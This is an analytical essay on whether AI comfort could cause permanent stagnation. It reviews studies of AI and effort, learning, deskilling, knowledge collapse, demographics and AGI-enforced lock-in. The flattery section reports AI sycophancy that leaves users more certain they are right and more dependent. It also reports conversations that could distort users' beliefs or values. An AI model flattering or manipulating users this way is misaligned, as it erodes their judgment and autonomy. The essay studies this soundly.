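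| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large effects in the top row are unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. The rule therefore removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before providing the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment found a clear difference in skipping, but in a much smaller sample.

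How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two subgroups had performed about equally well beforehand. But they chose how to use the AI, so the people who wanted answers may have cared less about the task.

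Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. Either process could reinforce itself. A more mundane explanation is that the control group had practiced more, and people tend to skip problems they can't do.

The experiments ended minutes after participants lost access to the AI, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. A four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), offers some evidence that it fades. Participants judged items with an AI's help and then new ones alone. They became less accurate from week to week when tested immediately after using the AI, but their accuracy at the start of each session didn't show a comparable fall. They seem to have recovered between sessions, though they didn't become better at spotting falsehoods.

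### What students learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school trial, which took place in Turkey. Some high-school students received a tool like ordinary ChatGPT, and others received a tutor that withheld answers and followed guidance from teachers. Both ran on GPT-4. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

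An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with the tutor did 127% better. Once the AI was gone, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than students who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards prevented much of this harm. The trial involved one school and a few hours of practice, and it used GPT-4, which was much worse at mathematics than the models students use now.

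In a Stanford review of November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched 1,686 papers for other studies that could distinguish cause from coincidence, and found 52. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use consistently helped or harmed them. Most of the papers came from preprint collections, and much of the newer research concerned universities.

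Two studies in the review deal with effort as well as test scores. In one, by Barcaui, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation, some with ChatGPT and some with conventional resources. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it and the others spent 5.8. The ChatGPT group also showed less understanding of the subject on a surprise test 45 days later. The study was small and covered a single assignment, but a 45% cut in working time is a large reduction in effort.

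The other study, by Rismanchian and colleagues, used 3.2 million interactions with an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot than on graph problems, which were harder to enter. On supervised questions, the odds of answering a pasteable problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, but the data show what students did outside an experiment.

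The review also contains trials in which AI improved learning, and one very large trial in which it made little difference:

| Students | What the AI did | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Guided pairs of students in half of their mathematics lessons | Eight weeks | Scores 0.258 standard deviations higher than with usual teaching |
| 770 in high school, Taiwan | Chose the order of practice problems in a programming course | Five months | Scores without AI 0.15 standard deviations higher than with a fixed order |
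| 211 undergraduates, United States | Helped them learn an unfamiliar technical topic | Follow-up after one week | Knew more than students with traditional resources, both immediately and a week later |
| 6,997 in grades 6–8, United States | Gave hints and explanations on a mathematics platform | Delayed test | Slower practice and no overall gain |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The students used Google's Gemini model, and Google helped run the trial. Teachers also set the objectives and led class discussions, so the reorganized lessons may explain part of the gain. In Taiwan both groups had an AI tutor, so the trial shows the value of well-chosen exercises, not of AI itself.

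Making students work harder for an answer doesn't always help. In a trial by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students were given either an answer and explanation immediately or a series of hints first. The hints led to more mental effort and lower scores. An AI therefore can't serve learners well just by refusing to give answers.

AI can also affect the motivation of people who aren't using it. In a study of 193 Turkish teachers, Sungu and colleagues gave some of them a teaching chatbot for a semester. Those teachers mostly used it to generate materials, which they hardly revised. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the chatbot. Average exam scores didn't change.

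### Skill at work

Endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, are a good test of whether experienced people lose skills when AI helps them, because software can now mark possible growths on their screens. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

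A comparison of two periods can't rule out the effects of other changes between them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the periods and that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds the season and longer-term trends as possible explanations. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

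A longer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

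| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors appeared to improve after using AI, but the improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The three who had found polyps least often at the start performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, so they pulled the group's average down less than before. The trial therefore also provides little evidence about those three individually.

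The Norwegian and Polish results differ, but both are compatible with a modest loss of skill. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted Polish figure was 0.69, with an overlapping interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Polish doctors also kept switching between days with and without AI, which may have encouraged them to rely on it. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may never have relied on it much.

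Some workers get better at their jobs by using AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved around 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained most. During outages, agents who had used the system still worked faster than they had before it arrived. The study covered only one firm, which didn't introduce the system at random. Still, novices could imitate the suggested replies, whereas doctors may not learn how to search for polyps from software that draws a box around them.

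### Boredom and bigger projects

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments on motivation with 3,562 people. The tasks included writing an email, a Facebook post and a performance review (Fortune, 2025). Participants who used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone reported 11% less intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, and 20% more boredom. According to Dataconomy (2025), they also felt more in control without the AI, and its help didn't improve what they wrote afterwards.

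The main weakness is that people rated their feelings minutes after finishing short office tasks. It is also unclear whether the boredom is a bad sign, because someone who no longer enjoys writing performance reviews without AI may have lost interest in effort, or may want to spend the time on something harder.

Comfort could make a civilization stagnate only if people liked being passive, and they don't always. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people who were passive in the early stages of creative work could be less satisfied and produce worse results. Writers who were better to begin with may suffer more. That is worrying if progress depends on a talented minority, but their dissatisfaction also gives them a reason to do more of the work themselves.

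AI can also make people more ambitious. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they wouldn't otherwise have done about 27% of the work they did with Claude. This included exploratory projects and useful tools that hadn't seemed worth the time. Some employees reported working outside their specialities, while others worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's output. The respondents were describing their employer's product and there was no comparison group, so the 27% isn't a good estimate for anyone else. But the survey does show a response that trials with fixed tasks can't detect, because a participant who has to solve fifteen fraction problems can't choose to attempt something larger.

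### Flattery and dependence

In most of these studies, the AI reduced effort by doing the work. Flattery could reduce it by making people think no work is needed. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025). Some participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic advice became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

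This study is the clearest experimental support for the worry about pleasing AI, because people preferred the adviser that excused them from doing something difficult. But it measured intentions after a brief exchange. It didn't track who later apologized, or test whether people who are used to flattery stop taking it seriously.

In a longer study reported in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or unrestricted conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and showed more signs of emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare four weeks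 of use with none.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could weaken a user's independent judgment. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. About 1 in 2,100 had a severe potential to distort the user's values, and 1 in 6,000 had a severe potential to lead the user to act against those values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Milder cases were much more common.

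Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, at least at the time. This fits the idea that momentary approval is a poor guide to people's considered aims. But the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm and couldn't follow users after the conversations ended. Severe cases are also too rare to represent AI's effect on the typical user, though milder ones could add up.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

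Even if AI leaves each person better off today, people may stop producing the knowledge that everyone depends on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how this could happen in an economic model without flattery or irrational behaviour.

A doctor treating a rash needs general knowledge about skin diseases and specific knowledge about her patient. By studying the case, she learns mostly about the patient, but she also gains a little general knowledge about the disease, which could help other doctors. In the model, AI supplies only the specific knowledge.

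Let $X$ be the precision of a society's general knowledge and $Y$ the precision of one person's specific knowledge. In the simplest version of the model, that person's payoff is

$$U = G(X)\,G(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $e$ is the effort they choose, $\alpha$ determines how quickly effort becomes costly, and $G$ is the probability that a guess is accurate enough to be useful. The two probabilities multiply, so specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Specific knowledge comes from three sources:

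$$Y = Y_0 + \lambda_I e + \tau$$

These are what the person knew already ($Y_0$), their own effort, with $\lambda_I$ measuring how much they learn from it, and the AI's advice, with precision $\tau$. When $\tau$ is high, they have less to gain from effort, so a rational person makes less of it. General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

$$X_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\Sigma^2 + \dfrac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t}}$$

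Here $I$ is the number of people who share what they learn, $\lambda_G$ is how much general knowledge their effort yields, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast knowledge goes out of date.

People put in less effort than would be best for everyone because each person's contribution to $X$ is too small to affect their own payoff. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who fixes a rare bug. A clear public explanation would help many future programmers, but the engineer gains little by writing it.

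Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly effort responds to reward. In the model, the elasticity $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha - 1)$ is the percentage by which effort rises when the reward rises by 1%. When general knowledge, $X$, is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, while the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $X$ halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, so knowledge recovers, but if $\varepsilon$ is 6, they cut it to an eighth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

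When the elasticity is below 4, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but any stock that starts above zero settles at a stable positive level. When it is above 4, a society can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none. Better AI then raises the minimum stock the society needs to avoid ending up with none, and past a critical accuracy it always ends up with none. People's welfare therefore rises with the AI's accuracy at first and later falls. For a society in danger of losing its general knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues propose withholding AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting the AI's accuracy. They also find that better sharing of what people learn always helps.

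This supports the earlier point that aligning each AI with its own user isn't enough, since every AI in the model gives its user honest and useful advice. But people in a collapsed society are worse off than before and aren't content. They make no effort because effort no longer achieves anything. They would gladly escape if enough others joined them, so the collapse is more a failure of coordination than an effect of comfort.

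*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the relevant elasticity. An elasticity above 4 would be remarkable, because most estimates of how much people's working hours respond to wages are below 1. The effort they put into learning may respond more, however. The threshold could also be lower. In one extension of the model, general knowledge comes disproportionately from the hardest work. If doubling effort quadruples a person's contribution in that version, an elasticity above 2 is enough for the trap to exist.

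The same critique questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in another extension and find that knowledge then never falls to zero, although better AI advice still reduces human effort. AI already produces new mathematics that computers can check, so the stock of knowledge that remains might be large in mathematics but much smaller in fields where checking an idea takes years. Where AI made most of the discoveries, technology could keep advancing even if people stopped striving.

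The model also treats everyone in a period as identical. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that it has no overlapping generations, and so no older people who pass on what they know. Nobody in the model earns a salary or a reputation by adding to general knowledge, as professors do. Teaching by older people and rewards for research would both slow a collapse, though a government that thought AI had made research unnecessary might stop paying professors.

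There is some evidence for the first step of this process. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. With fewer public answers, other people have less to learn from. However, many of the missing questions may have been routine ones that chatbots now answer privately, and the decline doesn't show that programmers know less.

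### From weeks to generations

There is fairly good evidence that people put less effort into a task when AI helps with it, as one would expect of a labour-saving tool. People who let AI do an exercise often learn less from it. The evidence that they then try less hard at other things is limited, consisting mainly of skipped questions and reports of boredom within minutes of losing the AI. None of these studies shows people giving up a long-term ambition.

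Most of the participants also grew up without AI and had already learned to read and do fractions. They could get worse at those skills, but a child who has always had AI might never learn them, and no trial has followed such a child to adulthood. Short studies of adults may therefore underestimate the danger. They may also exaggerate it, because schools and employers can change what they ask for. If calculation becomes trivial, a teacher can set a project that would take a month to calculate by hand.

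The effect in one generation is a poor guide to the effect after ten. If AI reduced effort once by 5%, effort would stay at 95% of its present level, but if each generation tried 5% less hard than its parents, it would fall to about 60% after ten generations. Losses would accumulate this way only if something passed them on, such as parents and teachers expecting less because they had done less themselves. The existing trials can't distinguish a single drop from one that repeats each generation.

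A better study would start with children and continue for at least fifteen years. Researchers would randomly assign participating schools to use an assistant that gives answers on request, one that coaches, or no AI in lessons. They couldn't keep children from using AI at home, so they would have to record each child's total use and compare the groups as originally assigned. Every few years, they would test what participants could do alone. They would also let participants choose from projects ranging from easy to very hard, with AI available for all of them, and record which ones they chose and how long they persisted.

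The study would need to be large, because the people who matter most for exploration and research are a minority. Suppose that 10% of young adults normally take on a difficult, years-long project, and that the answer-giving assistant reduces this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group if they assigned people individually, and perhaps three times as many because they would be assigning whole schools. They would then have to follow the participants' children, or the pupils of those who became teachers, to learn whether the loss accumulates across generations.

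Participants who did badly alone but chose harder projects when they had AI would depend on it but would not have lost their ambition. If the group whose AI gave them answers chose easier projects even with its help, and their children chose easier ones still, that would provide the evidence for stagnation that is currently missing.

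## Whether stagnation could reach everyone and last

If AI lowered ambition a little in each generation, the effect would vary from family to family. Some parents would keep chatbots out of the house, and some religious communities would ban them. For a whole civilization to stagnate, these people would eventually have to give in or stay too few to matter.

### The people who resist

Miller thinks that parents who can resist simulated rewards will pass the necessary traits on to their children, and that their descendants will have more self-control and a "horror of virtual entertainment, psychoactive drugs, and contraception". He sees Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists as early examples, and predicts that such people will "inherit the earth". This fits badly with his explanation for why we haven't found aliens, because aliens who resisted would also have hard-working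 descendants, who could colonize the galaxy.

Hanson's version of the argument relies more on culture than on genes. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he links falling birth rates to a global elite culture that celebrates careers more than parenthood. He expects the groups that eventually reverse the trend to be fertile and insular, because large families don't make a group grow if the children leave. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he adds that societies have consistently failed when they tried to reverse falling fertility, so he doubts governments will solve the problem first.

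A simple model shows how quickly selection could work. Suppose that 0.1% of people resist comfort and that their numbers grow by 2% a year, while everyone else's shrink by 0.5%. If $R_0$ and $M_0$ are the starting sizes of the resisters and the majority, $g$ is the resisters' growth rate and $s$ is the rate at which the majority shrinks, the two groups are equal after

$$t = \frac{\ln(M_0/R_0)}{g+s} = \frac{\ln 999}{0.025} \approx 276 \text{ years}$$

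With eight billion people at the start, each group would then have about two billion. The result doesn't depend much on how rare resisters are. Even if only one person in a million resisted, the groups would be equal in size after about 553 years.

Defection matters much more. Let $d$ be the fraction of resisters who leave each year. If the model simply removes them, the denominator becomes $g+s-d$. Equality then takes about 1,400 years if 2% leave each year, and never comes if 2.5% leave. But people who leave don't vanish. If they join the majority and have families of the same size as everyone else there, the two groups change according to

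$$\frac{dR}{dt} = (g-d)R, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = -sM + dR$$

and, as long as $d$ is below $g+s$, the resisters' share of the population approaches $1 - d/(g+s)$.

| Resisters who leave each year | Resisters' net growth | Years until the groups are equal | Resisters' long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 276 | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 534 | 60% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | Never | 40% |
| 2% | None | Never | 20% |
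| 2.5% | −0.5% | Never | Approaches zero |

Resisters can keep a civilization going even if they remain a minority. If 1.5% of them left each year, their numbers would still double about every 140 years. The important threshold is therefore a departure rate of 2% a year, at which their numbers would stop growing.

### How many children stay

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, are the best-known test case. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they grew from about 5,000 people in 1920 to about 280,000 in 2013, even though many members left. That is an average of 4.3% a year, more than twice the rate in the model.

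Sociologists usually estimate that about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults. Losing 15% of each generation is equivalent to losing about 0.6% of the group a year. If each couple has six children, about five stay, so each generation is roughly two and a half times the size of the one before. Ignoring early deaths and people who never marry, such a group would stop growing only if fewer than a third of its children stayed. A group with three children per couple would need to keep two-thirds of them to avoid shrinking.

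Hanson is more cautious. So many young people leave high-fertility groups that he isn't sure all these groups can sustain their growth. The Amish have managed it for a century, but as a tiny minority with plenty of land and a large economy around them. At the same rate, they would number eight billion by about 2250, and most of them could not live in small farming communities. Many would have to move to cities, where it would be harder to keep their children away from everyone else's way of life.

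AI could raise or lower retention. A teenager with a secret phone could have an AI companion that sympathized with every complaint about the elders. But a community could give its children an AI tutor that taught only what the elders approved, which might keep more of them from leaving than a village school does.

Even if resisters prevail, they may not restart progress. The Amish, for example, generally end formal schooling after eighth grade, and they would have to change a great deal to develop technology as advanced as a starship. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson forecasts an economic decline and a pause in innovation that begin in about 40 years and last several centuries. Insular groups would then repopulate the world, and they would lose little by rejecting innovation because so little of it would be happening.

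A civilization like that would have stagnated, but not because of comfort, since its members would work hard and raise large families. Hanson's forecast also depends on innovation stopping when the population falls. If AI kept making discoveries, groups that rejected them would be at a growing disadvantage, and selection would favour people who could use advanced technology without becoming absorbed in it. No existing group is a clear example, though Hanson mentions Mormons and Orthodox Jews among those that have kept high birth rates while staying closely connected to the wider culture.

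### Rivalry between states

States could interrupt stagnation much faster than birth rates could. From the 1630s, Japan's rulers barred most foreigners from entering and most Japanese from leaving. The policy lasted more than two hundred years, until American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s. About fifty years later, an industrialized Japan defeated Russia in a war. Japan's isolation lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone, although the Japanese hadn't isolated themselves out of contentment.

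A contented country would face the same problem if a rival kept developing weapons. Its government might try to revive ambition through schools, prizes or conscription, or the rival might take over. Either way, stagnation would not be universal. Fear of being taken over might even keep a country from stagnating, because governments watch one another closely and would probably notice a rival pulling ahead.

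But military competition rewards capable states, and a state can be capable without ambitious citizens. A government with enough AI could leave weapons research and intelligence work to machines and a small staff while the rest of the population watched films. Such a state might keep up with its rivals for centuries. Rivalry is therefore a strong reason to expect technology to keep advancing, but a weaker reason to expect most people to keep striving.

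### Progress without ambitious people

AI can already do a lot of research with little human direction, including mathematics and long programming tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

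The models are weaker when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

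Real research includes a lot of this less checkable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark trends imply with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the trends imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google did.

Even so, AI seems to be speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D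 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's staff are also among the most ambitious people in the industry, so faster progress there doesn't show what would happen if they stopped working. People now choose most of the research directions and decide which results matter. If AI never learned to do that, technological progress would still require some ambitious people, but perhaps only a few thousand, each directing many AI agents. A civilization could then keep developing even if 99.9% of its people had stopped trying. If AI did learn to choose research directions, progress might not require even those few thousand.

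Technology could therefore advance towards its limits while nearly everyone was idle. By Bostrom's definition, a civilization that reached technological maturity this way would have escaped permanent stagnation, although a perfectionist might still think its people were wasting their lives. The civilization's next steps would depend on who directed the machines.

### Would AI expand for contented people?

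Contented people might still want their machines to settle other stars. MacAskill and Assadi, in their essay for Forethought, consider an argument about what very rich people do with money they don't need. Suppose that someone spends $x$ on their own comfort and $y$ on some cause, and that their satisfaction is

$$U = \ln x + b\,y$$

Extra comfort matters less as $x$ grows, while each extra unit spent on the cause adds the same amount, $b$. The best choice for a person with total wealth $W$ is to spend the first $1/b$ on comfort and anything beyond that on the cause. If $b$ is one-millionth, a person with a thousand units spends all of them on comfort. A person with a billion units spends a million on comfort and the other 99.9% on the cause.

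MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this would lead people to do good, since the cause might be building endless temples or collecting star systems as a hobby. But the quality of the cause hardly matters for expansion. A thoroughly comfortable population could still have a few members who mildly preferred owning more galaxies to owning fewer, and that would be enough if AI made expansion easy.

The argument fails for people who have no such preference, or who would rather leave the stars alone. It also depends on the AI serving people's considered aims. An AI that had learned to please its users from moment to moment would have little reason to launch a probe that takes 10,000 years to arrive, because no current user would be alive to approve of the arrival. It might still launch one if users enjoyed the launch itself, but pleasing AI is more likely than other aligned AI to leave a civilization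 at home.

Even one AI owner who wanted to expand into space could end the stagnation, because a single successful self-replicating probe could begin an expansion. For stagnation to last, AI that otherwise faithfully served each of ten billion people would have to refuse anyone who asked to launch such a probe. It would do this only if somebody had given it a rule that overrode its users' wishes.

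### What could make it permanent

Several writers think AI could make such a rule last. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed treatment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) They call a feature of the world locked in at a particular time if its long-run future was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. By this standard, a thousand years of contentment isn't enough to make a society locked in, because it might still change its mind in the next century.

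MacAskill summarizes their mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It could do so in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the police and armed forces, or builds all their robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone making robots that don't.
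3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has to interpret the constitution. Storage would be the easiest part. If the government kept ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and replaced lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in $10^{20}$. A flaw that all the copies shared would be far more dangerous, because more copies wouldn't help.

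The government would not have to start with anything so durable. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. If a regime has a 90% chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, it has a 12% chance of surviving twenty periods, or about ten million years. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each decade has only a 0.5% chance of lasting five hundred years. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved with each new period, the regime would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

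A constitution that stopped development could make stagnation permanent. Bostrom's stable global regime is an example, and its citizens wouldn't have to be comfortable. But building such a regime would take decades of planning by people who badly wanted it to last. A society that had already stopped striving seems unlikely to do this, unless it told its AI to keep everything the way it was and the AI worked out how.

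Technology that changes people's preferences could also make stagnation last, and this route is more closely tied to comfort. In the past, values changed as ageing rulers died and children grew up with different ideas. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to live indefinitely, choose what their children want and modify their own desires. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a religious teacher and to keep that wish. A wish to be satisfied, and never to want anything that might cause disappointment, could also be self-preserving. Parents might choose it for their children out of kindness, without a government's involvement.

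This would still have to reach everyone, because parents who declined would have ambitious children. Selection would then favour those families, unless the others also chose to have many children. Selection would also weaken if people lived indefinitely, because the majority would no longer shrink. But in the simple model, if nobody left the resisters, they would catch up with a majority of constant size after about 345 years by growing 2% a year. To prevent that, the majority would need to limit how many children resisters could have or what those children were like.

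Finally, somebody would have to control everyone who wanted to leave. MacAskill and Assadi think star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances and the defender could surround the system with dust. They worry that the first groups to claim the stars might keep them forever. The same advantage would protect ambitious colonists, so once they had a self-sufficient colony at a distant star, a contented majority on Earth could do little to make them stagnate too.

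Universal stagnation would therefore have to take hold before anyone got away. A government could monitor every launch site and ban self-replicating machines, but it would have to stop every attempt for as long as the materials to build a probe existed. AI would make the monitoring much easier, but it might also make it easier to build a probe in secret.

### Objections to lock-in

The most common objection is that history has never gone long without change. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that constant change can end. His better argument is that change has had particular causes, including death, invention, rebellion and conquest, and that advanced technology could remove each of them.

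The possibility of new inventions weakens this argument when it is applied to stagnation. MacAskill expects a technologically mature society to be stable partly because it would have nothing left to discover. A civilization that stopped short of maturity would still have discoveries ahead of it, and anyone with a capable AI might make one. A contented society would be most stable if its machines had already discovered everything, but it would then have developed as far as it could.

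In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that living forever doesn't stop values from changing. Firms, clubs and cities have no natural lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Software can last forever too, but it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change. He also thinks immortal beings could go on competing, so lock-in would require one power to take over the world, which he considers unlikely. Even that power would have to deal with expanding aliens in about a billion years.

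Reloading the original AGI partly answers the point about software, which stops working mainly because people keep changing the things it has to work with. Those things would change more slowly in a stagnant society. But an AGI would still meet cases its makers never imagined, and faithful copies might apply the same rule in incompatible ways. The time limit set by aliens offers little reassurance, since a billion years is about as long as Earth is likely to stay habitable.

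Other people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, writes in *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his argument, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Their estimate covers every kind of lock-in, including a constitution that guaranteed everyone the right to explore, so the chance of permanent stagnation must be lower, and the chance of permanent stagnation caused by comfort must be lower still.

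Hanson is more worried about attempts to prevent lock-in. MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", in which a safe and stable world might spend centuries debating what a good future is before it settles the stars. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest campaigning for a temporary ban on space settlement, so nobody claims the stars too soon. Hanson thinks any authority strong enough to enforce such a pause could make its own values permanent. Comfort would add to this danger, because people enjoying the pause might keep voting to extend it. It would help a little to set a fixed end date, after which settlement became legal unless people agreed to a new ban. MacAskill and Assadi recommend similar reauthorization clauses for major treaties.

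### What comfort can and can't do alone

For a comfortable halt to become universal and permanent, all of the following conditions would have to hold:

| Condition | Would comfort produce it? | What else could? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone stops striving | Possibly, if the small effects seen so far grow over generations | Despair, or laws against ambitious projects |
| Groups that resist stop growing | Only if it lures away enough of their children | Limits on their births or upbringing |
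| No rival state keeps developing | No | A world government, or a treaty that AI enforces |
| AI doesn't continue development for itself or for a few owners | Only if every AI follows momentary wishes | A ban on such uses of AI |
| Nobody settles beyond reach | No | Control of every launch |
| People never change course | In part, because satisfied people have less reason to | An AI-enforced constitution, or fixed preferences |

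If each condition had an independent 50% chance, all six would hold less than 2% of the time. But they are not independent, because a world government with loyal AI could suppress resisters, end rivalry, restrict other AI, stop space launches and enforce the result indefinitely. The chance of permanent stagnation therefore depends mostly on whether such a government forms and opposes further development.

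Fear is a more likely motive than comfort for creating that government, since people who had narrowly survived an engineered plague might accept almost any controls to prevent another. Comfort could matter later, when the danger had passed and citizens had to decide whether to repeal the controls. If their AI kept them happy and gave them no reason to leave, few might bother to seek repeal.

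## How stagnation compares with other existential risks

Comfort is one of several things that could leave humanity with far less than it might have had. How much to worry about it depends partly on how it compares with the others, which include pandemics, dictators and AI that turns against people.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorts existential risks by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines.

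| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
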